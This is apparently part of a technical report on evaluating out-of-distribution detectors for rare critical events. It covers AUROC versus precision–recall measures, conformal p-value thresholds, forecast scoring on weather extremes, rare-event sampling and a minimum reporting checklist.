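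These limits assume that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts of one storm, or 500 neighbouring grid points in one heatwave, may provide little more evidence than a single event.

Comparisons between detectors are just as uncertain. Suppose one detector catches nine of ten events, and another catches seven of those nine and no others. The detectors differ on only two events. If they were equally good, one detector would still catch both of those events, and the other neither, half the time.

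AUROC is still imprecise when a test has few critical events. It is essentially the average, across events, of the share of ordinary inputs that score below each event. If there are many ordinary inputs and that share has a standard deviation of 0.2 across events, an AUROC based on ten events has a standard error of about 0.06.

False alarm rates are much easier to measure than detection rates because ordinary inputs are plentiful. With a million ordinary inputs, a false alarm rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.003 percentage points.

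### Choosing a measure

Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces two curves. The ROC curve plots the detection rate (the share of events caught) against the false alarm rate, and AUROC is the area under it. The precision–recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall. The area under this curve is called AUPRC or AUPR and is often computed as average precision.

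Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to the highest false alarm rate a user would accept. Dividing this area by that rate gives the average detection rate over the acceptable false alarm rates.

Two imaginary detectors for the archive with 100 events show how these measures can disagree. Detector A scores 60 events above every ordinary input and spreads the other 40 evenly among the ordinary inputs. Detector B spreads all 100 events evenly among the top 5% of ordinary inputs.

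| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| FPR95 | 38% | 0% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 0.1% false alarms | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Events caught with 1,000 false alarms | 60 | 2 |
| Events caught with 50,000 false alarms | 62 | 100 |

B has the better AUROC and FPR95. But a team that can check only about 1,000 flags would find 60 events with A and 2 with B. If the team could check 50,000, B would be better. The team can use the last two rows to choose between A and B once it knows how many flags it can check.

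*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) includes a measure of this kind, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. For the archive, the false alarm rate would have to be much lower.

The area under the precision–recall curve also depends on how many events the test set contains. If the team tested the same detectors on 100 events and 100 ordinary inputs, the area would be about 0.86 for A and 0.95 for B, so B would now rank above A. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs.

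For data that arrive over time, the user also needs to know how soon the detector flags an anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures this delay for nine types of injected anomaly. For eight of the nine types, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate at 95% detection. In the harder cases, however, a detector could separate normal from anomalous data well and still be slow to cross its threshold.

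### The case against a general rule

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is not always a better measure than AUROC when events are rare. Many authors recommend it for such cases. *What Information Matters?* (2026), for example, calls it more suitable for imbalanced data because AUROC can be overly optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

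Their argument compares what the two areas average. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen event, f(t) the false alarm rate with the threshold at t, and r(t) the share of all inputs above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t) / r(t)]

A strict threshold flags few inputs, so dividing by r(t) gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores, whereas AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

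For example, suppose ten inputs include two events, ranked second and tenth from the top. The AUROC is 0.44 and the average precision is 0.35. Moving either event up one place raises the AUROC to 0.50. But average precision rises to 0.60 if the second-ranked event moves to first, and only to 0.36 if the tenth-ranked event moves to ninth. Whether moving the higher-ranked event is more useful depends on how many inputs the user will check, not on how rare events are.

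McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing a model by AUPRC can favour groups in which events are more common. In a simulation of two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the highest AUPRC. The ranking got worse in the 1% group. When they chose by AUROC instead, it improved in both groups.

On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates, and the effect was mild even where the rates differed more. A hospital network could still have this problem if it tunes one detector for both a specialist clinic with many critical cases and a general clinic with few.

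McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when it is not known how serious the errors are, or when misses are much more serious than false alarms. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are very serious and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive tests.

The advice for cases where misses are serious assumes that the user will lower the threshold to avoid them. A telescope team with limited observing time, or a particle trigger with a fixed rate budget, can't do that. Choosing by AUROC would favor detector B in both cases. For critical events, the detection rate at the actual budget is a better basis for the choice than the area under either curve.

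### A threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate

To stay within a budget, the user needs a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Conformal p-values provide one without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The user sets aside n ordinary inputs that the detector has not trained on, called the calibration set. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

p(s) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

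If three of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. The user flags the input if its p-value is at most the chosen false alarm rate α.

The rule works because an ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration inputs and the new input carries no information. The probability that an ordinary input gets a p-value of α or less is then at most α, even if the detector is poor.

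With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With 5,000, even the strangest input gets a p-value of 1/5,001, so the detector never flags anything. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes the same problem for weighted p-values, which give some calibration inputs more influence than others.

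Even 9,999 calibration inputs is a minimum, because the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the actual false alarm rate with a given set follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 9,999 inputs and α = 1/10,000, l is 1, and about 5% of calibration sets give a rate above 3 in 10,000, three times the target.

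*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold so that the rate stays below α with a stated probability. Keeping the rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% probability takes about 30,000 calibration inputs.

A user may care more about the share of false flags on a shortlist than about the false alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the inputs up to that rank. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false flags at or below q, even though the p-values share a calibration set. Shortlisting 100 inputs out of a million with q = 10% requires p-values of at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

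### When ordinary inputs differ from the calibration set

More calibration inputs don't help if they differ from the ordinary inputs the detector will receive. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) show this with the public LHC Olympics data in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. Physicists searching for a new particle at one mass calibrate on collisions at neighbouring masses. The classifier's scores had become correlated with mass, so ordinary collisions in the search region got p-values that were too small. Taken at face value, these p-values implied an excess of about 46 standard deviations, even with no new particle present.

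Weighting the calibration data to correct for the difference removed the excess. The failure is also easy to check for with a sample of known ordinary inputs, because their p-values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. A laboratory could run this check each month to see whether an ageing instrument has made its calibration set out of date.

### Why the guarantee does not cover misses

The calibration set contains only ordinary inputs, so it can't show how critical events will score. Suppose a detector scores every input at random. Its conformal p-values are still valid, but at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 it catches only 1 in 10,000 critical events. A better detector may catch far more with the same conformal guarantee.

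No score beats random guessing against every OOD distribution, so a bound on misses requires either examples of events or assumptions about them. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) cites PAC-Wrap, a method that bounds both error rates in a semi-supervised setting. Such a bound can apply only to events like the available examples, and with ten examples it can't be much tighter than the limits above.

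*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes versions of AUROC and FPR95 that replace the measured false alarm rate with a cautious estimate. This corrects for a small calibration set but not for a small number of events.

### Scoring forecasts only after extremes

A test can also go wrong by ignoring false alarms. If researchers score weather forecasts only on days that broke a record, a model's false predictions of records on other days don't count against it.

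*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which this makes a deliberately bad forecast look better than the best possible one. The outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The best forecast equals the predictable part, and the bad one always adds 2.5 to it.

| Cases scored | Mean squared error, best forecast | Mean squared error, bad forecast |
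|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Highest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 1.61 |

As in the earlier temperature example, even the best forecast is too low on average when outcomes are extreme, here by 1.37. The bad forecast is too high by only 1.13 on average. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this bias.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) notes that some recent evaluations of AI weather models still have this problem. It affects the comparison in which the physics-based model HRES beat AI models on record-breaking weather. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored HRES and three AI models on the same forecasts from 2022. When they counted only cases in which a record was broken, HRES was generally best, as in the earlier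 comparison. The table shows what that score leaves out for heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but also predicted many that never happened. On a score that includes false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the record.

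Biegert and colleagues assessed how informative the forecasts were separately from how well calibrated they were, and found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records. The earlier result in favour of HRES is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that AI models can't handle unprecedented weather. Much of the gap arises because AI models predict records too rarely. An emergency planner might still prefer HRES if missing a heat record is much worse than issuing a false warning.

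*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the conversion used the outcomes of the same forecasts being scored, so the results describe each model's potential performance. A forecaster would have to learn the conversion from past cases, which include few record-breaking events.

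An OOD detector tested only on critical events can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. Every test of critical events therefore also needs ordinary inputs from the same period and instrument.

### Getting more events

There are several ways to test a detector on more events, but each assumes something about how those events relate to future ones.

| Source of events | Main assumption |
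|---|---|
| Real events, reported by type | Future events of each type resemble past ones |
| Known types withheld in turn | Unknown types differ from known ones about as much as known types differ from each other |
| Simulated signals added to real data | The signals, and the way they enter the data, are realistic |
| Rare-event sampling in a simulator | The simulator produces realistic extremes at the right frequency |
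| Artificial extremes from a differentiable model | The model remains accurate for states beyond the historical record |

Reporting real events by type makes the weakest assumption but adds no data. If 100 events fall into ten equal types, each type has only ten, and the limits are wide again.

To test whether a detector can handle something new, researchers withhold one type of event from the training data, retrain both the model and the detector, and test on the withheld type. They then repeat this for the other types. The cyclone experiment did the first part for a weather model. Researchers must choose any settings without using the withheld type, or the event is no longer unknown to the detector.

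For claims about unknown types, the sample size is the number of types, not the number of examples. A detector that catches all ten withheld types could still fail on up to 26% of new types, even if those ten were a random sample. Withheld types are rarely a random sample, because people tend to recognise and name the more conspicuous types first.

Injecting simulated signals into real data can supply as many test examples as needed. An astronomer could add 3,000 simulated gravitational lenses to real galaxy images and measure the miss rate at each brightness. The error bars would be narrow, but they would apply only to simulated lenses. A detector might also respond to traces of the editing, such as a change in the noise. As a control, the astronomer should run ordinary images through the same software with the lens brightness set to zero, then check that the false alarm rate is the same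 as for unedited images.

### Sampling rare heatwaves

A simulator can produce extremes with known probabilities, but waiting for them takes too long. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, speed this up by steering a climate model towards heatwaves. They run 400 simulations of a summer in parallel. At set times, a fast AI emulator forecasts how hot each one will become, and the algorithm copies the runs forecast to be hottest and stops others. It also weights the runs so that the copying doesn't distort the estimated probabilities. For instance, if a run is split into four copies, each carries a quarter of its weight.

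The 400 steered runs gave accurate estimates for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest as rare as once in 50,000 years, judged against 50,000 ordinary runs. Without steering, 400 runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The AI emulator ranked runs well enough to choose which to copy, but it could not have replaced the climate model. When Lancelin and colleagues sampled heatwaves directly from the emulator, the frequencies were wrong even for events expected about once a decade.

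For a detector test, the weights make it possible to estimate the miss rate over all heatwaves of a given severity:

miss rate = (sum of the weights of missed events) / (sum of the weights of all events)

If one heatwave has a weight of 4 and another a weight of 1, missing only the second gives a weighted miss rate of 20%, compared with 50% unweighted. Runs copied from the same parent resemble each other, so 100 heatwaves from five parents provide less information than 100 independent ones. Repeating the whole procedure several times gives a more realistic error bar.

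Lancelin and colleagues don't address how closely the climate model's extremes match real ones. A detector could perform well on simulated heatwaves and still miss a real one that involves a process the model simulates badly, such as drying soil.

### Manufacturing a storm

Artificially created extreme events come with no estimate of how likely they are. Hakim and Agrawal used a differentiable weather model, one that can be used to calculate how a small change to any starting value would alter the forecast. To make their Sandy-like version of Hurricane Fiona, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to lower the forecast pressure at Sandy's landfall point, while penalising large changes.

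The strength of the penalty on the size of the changes controls how extreme the storm becomes. The unaltered forecast had a minimum pressure of 976 hPa. The minimum fell to 940 hPa with a penalty five times the standard strength, to 919 hPa with the standard penalty, and to 896 hPa with no penalty. A researcher could use such a series to find the severity at which a detector begins to respond.

A miss rate over these storms would have no clear meaning, because nobody knows how likely each one is. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting states came close to the manufactured storm. Hakim and Agrawal warn that their coarse model does not resolve a hurricane's core. The model combines physical equations with corrections learned from past weather, and those corrections may be unreliable in an unprecedented storm. Such storms are best used to find a detector's weaknesses. If the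 detector accepts one that experts consider plausible, that is a reason to investigate, but catching them all is not evidence of a low miss rate in practice.

### A test grid for several data types

A single miss rate across several data types can hide a detector's weakness on one type or on the relation between types. A test should therefore vary where the problem lies and how severe it is. The grid below extends the galaxy test proposed earlier to objects with an image, a spectrum and a light curve.

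| What is affected | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Stray light at 1% of sky brightness | 10% | 100% |
| Spectrum | Wavelengths shifted by 0.1 pixel | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |
| Light curve | 5% of the observations missing | 25% | 75% |
| Image–spectrum relation | Spectrum of a galaxy with the same type, brightness and distance | Same type only | Random galaxy |
| Image–light curve relation | Light curve of a neighbour with similar variability | Neighbour with different variability | Random object |
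| Spectrum–light curve relation | Light curve of an object in the same subclass | Same broad class | Random object |

The levels are examples, and a laboratory should choose its own by their effect on its results. For instance, a mild fault could shift the inferred quantity by half its error bar and a severe one by five error bars. The laboratory should also add real rare objects, since a detector that catches every artificial fault may still miss a lens. Every row needs unaltered objects for comparison.

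The grid has 18 cells. If a cell has 59 examples and none are missed, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. That takes 1,062 examples across the grid. Having 95% confidence in all 18 limits at once takes 115 examples per cell with a Bonferroni correction, or 2,070 in total. Artificial faults make these numbers feasible, but few real event types have that many examples.

The laboratory should average the cells only if it knows how often each problem occurs. Otherwise, it can report the mildest level in each row at which the detector meets the required detection rate within the alarm budget.

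### The minimum report

The table lists what a reader should expect from any claim that a detector catches critical events, with an invented example for gravitational lenses.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The number of independent events and where they came from | 20 confirmed lenses, all absent from training and tuning |
| Misses for each event type, with an upper limit | 3 of 20 missed, so up to 34% possible at 95% confidence |
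| The false alarm rate and how the threshold was set | 0.1%, from 50,000 ordinary galaxies in the same survey, before testing on the lenses |
| Flags expected in use, at a stated base rate | 1,085 flags per million galaxies, of which 85 are lenses if there are 100 per million |
| The alarm budget | Astronomers can check 1,200 flags per million galaxies |
| Results on artificial events, kept separate | 6% of 3,000 injected lenses missed, mostly the faintest |
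| For several data types, results by fault and severity | Random spectrum swaps caught, but most swaps between similar galaxies missed |
| A simple baseline at the same false alarm rate | A nearest-neighbour score caught 14 of the same 20 lenses |
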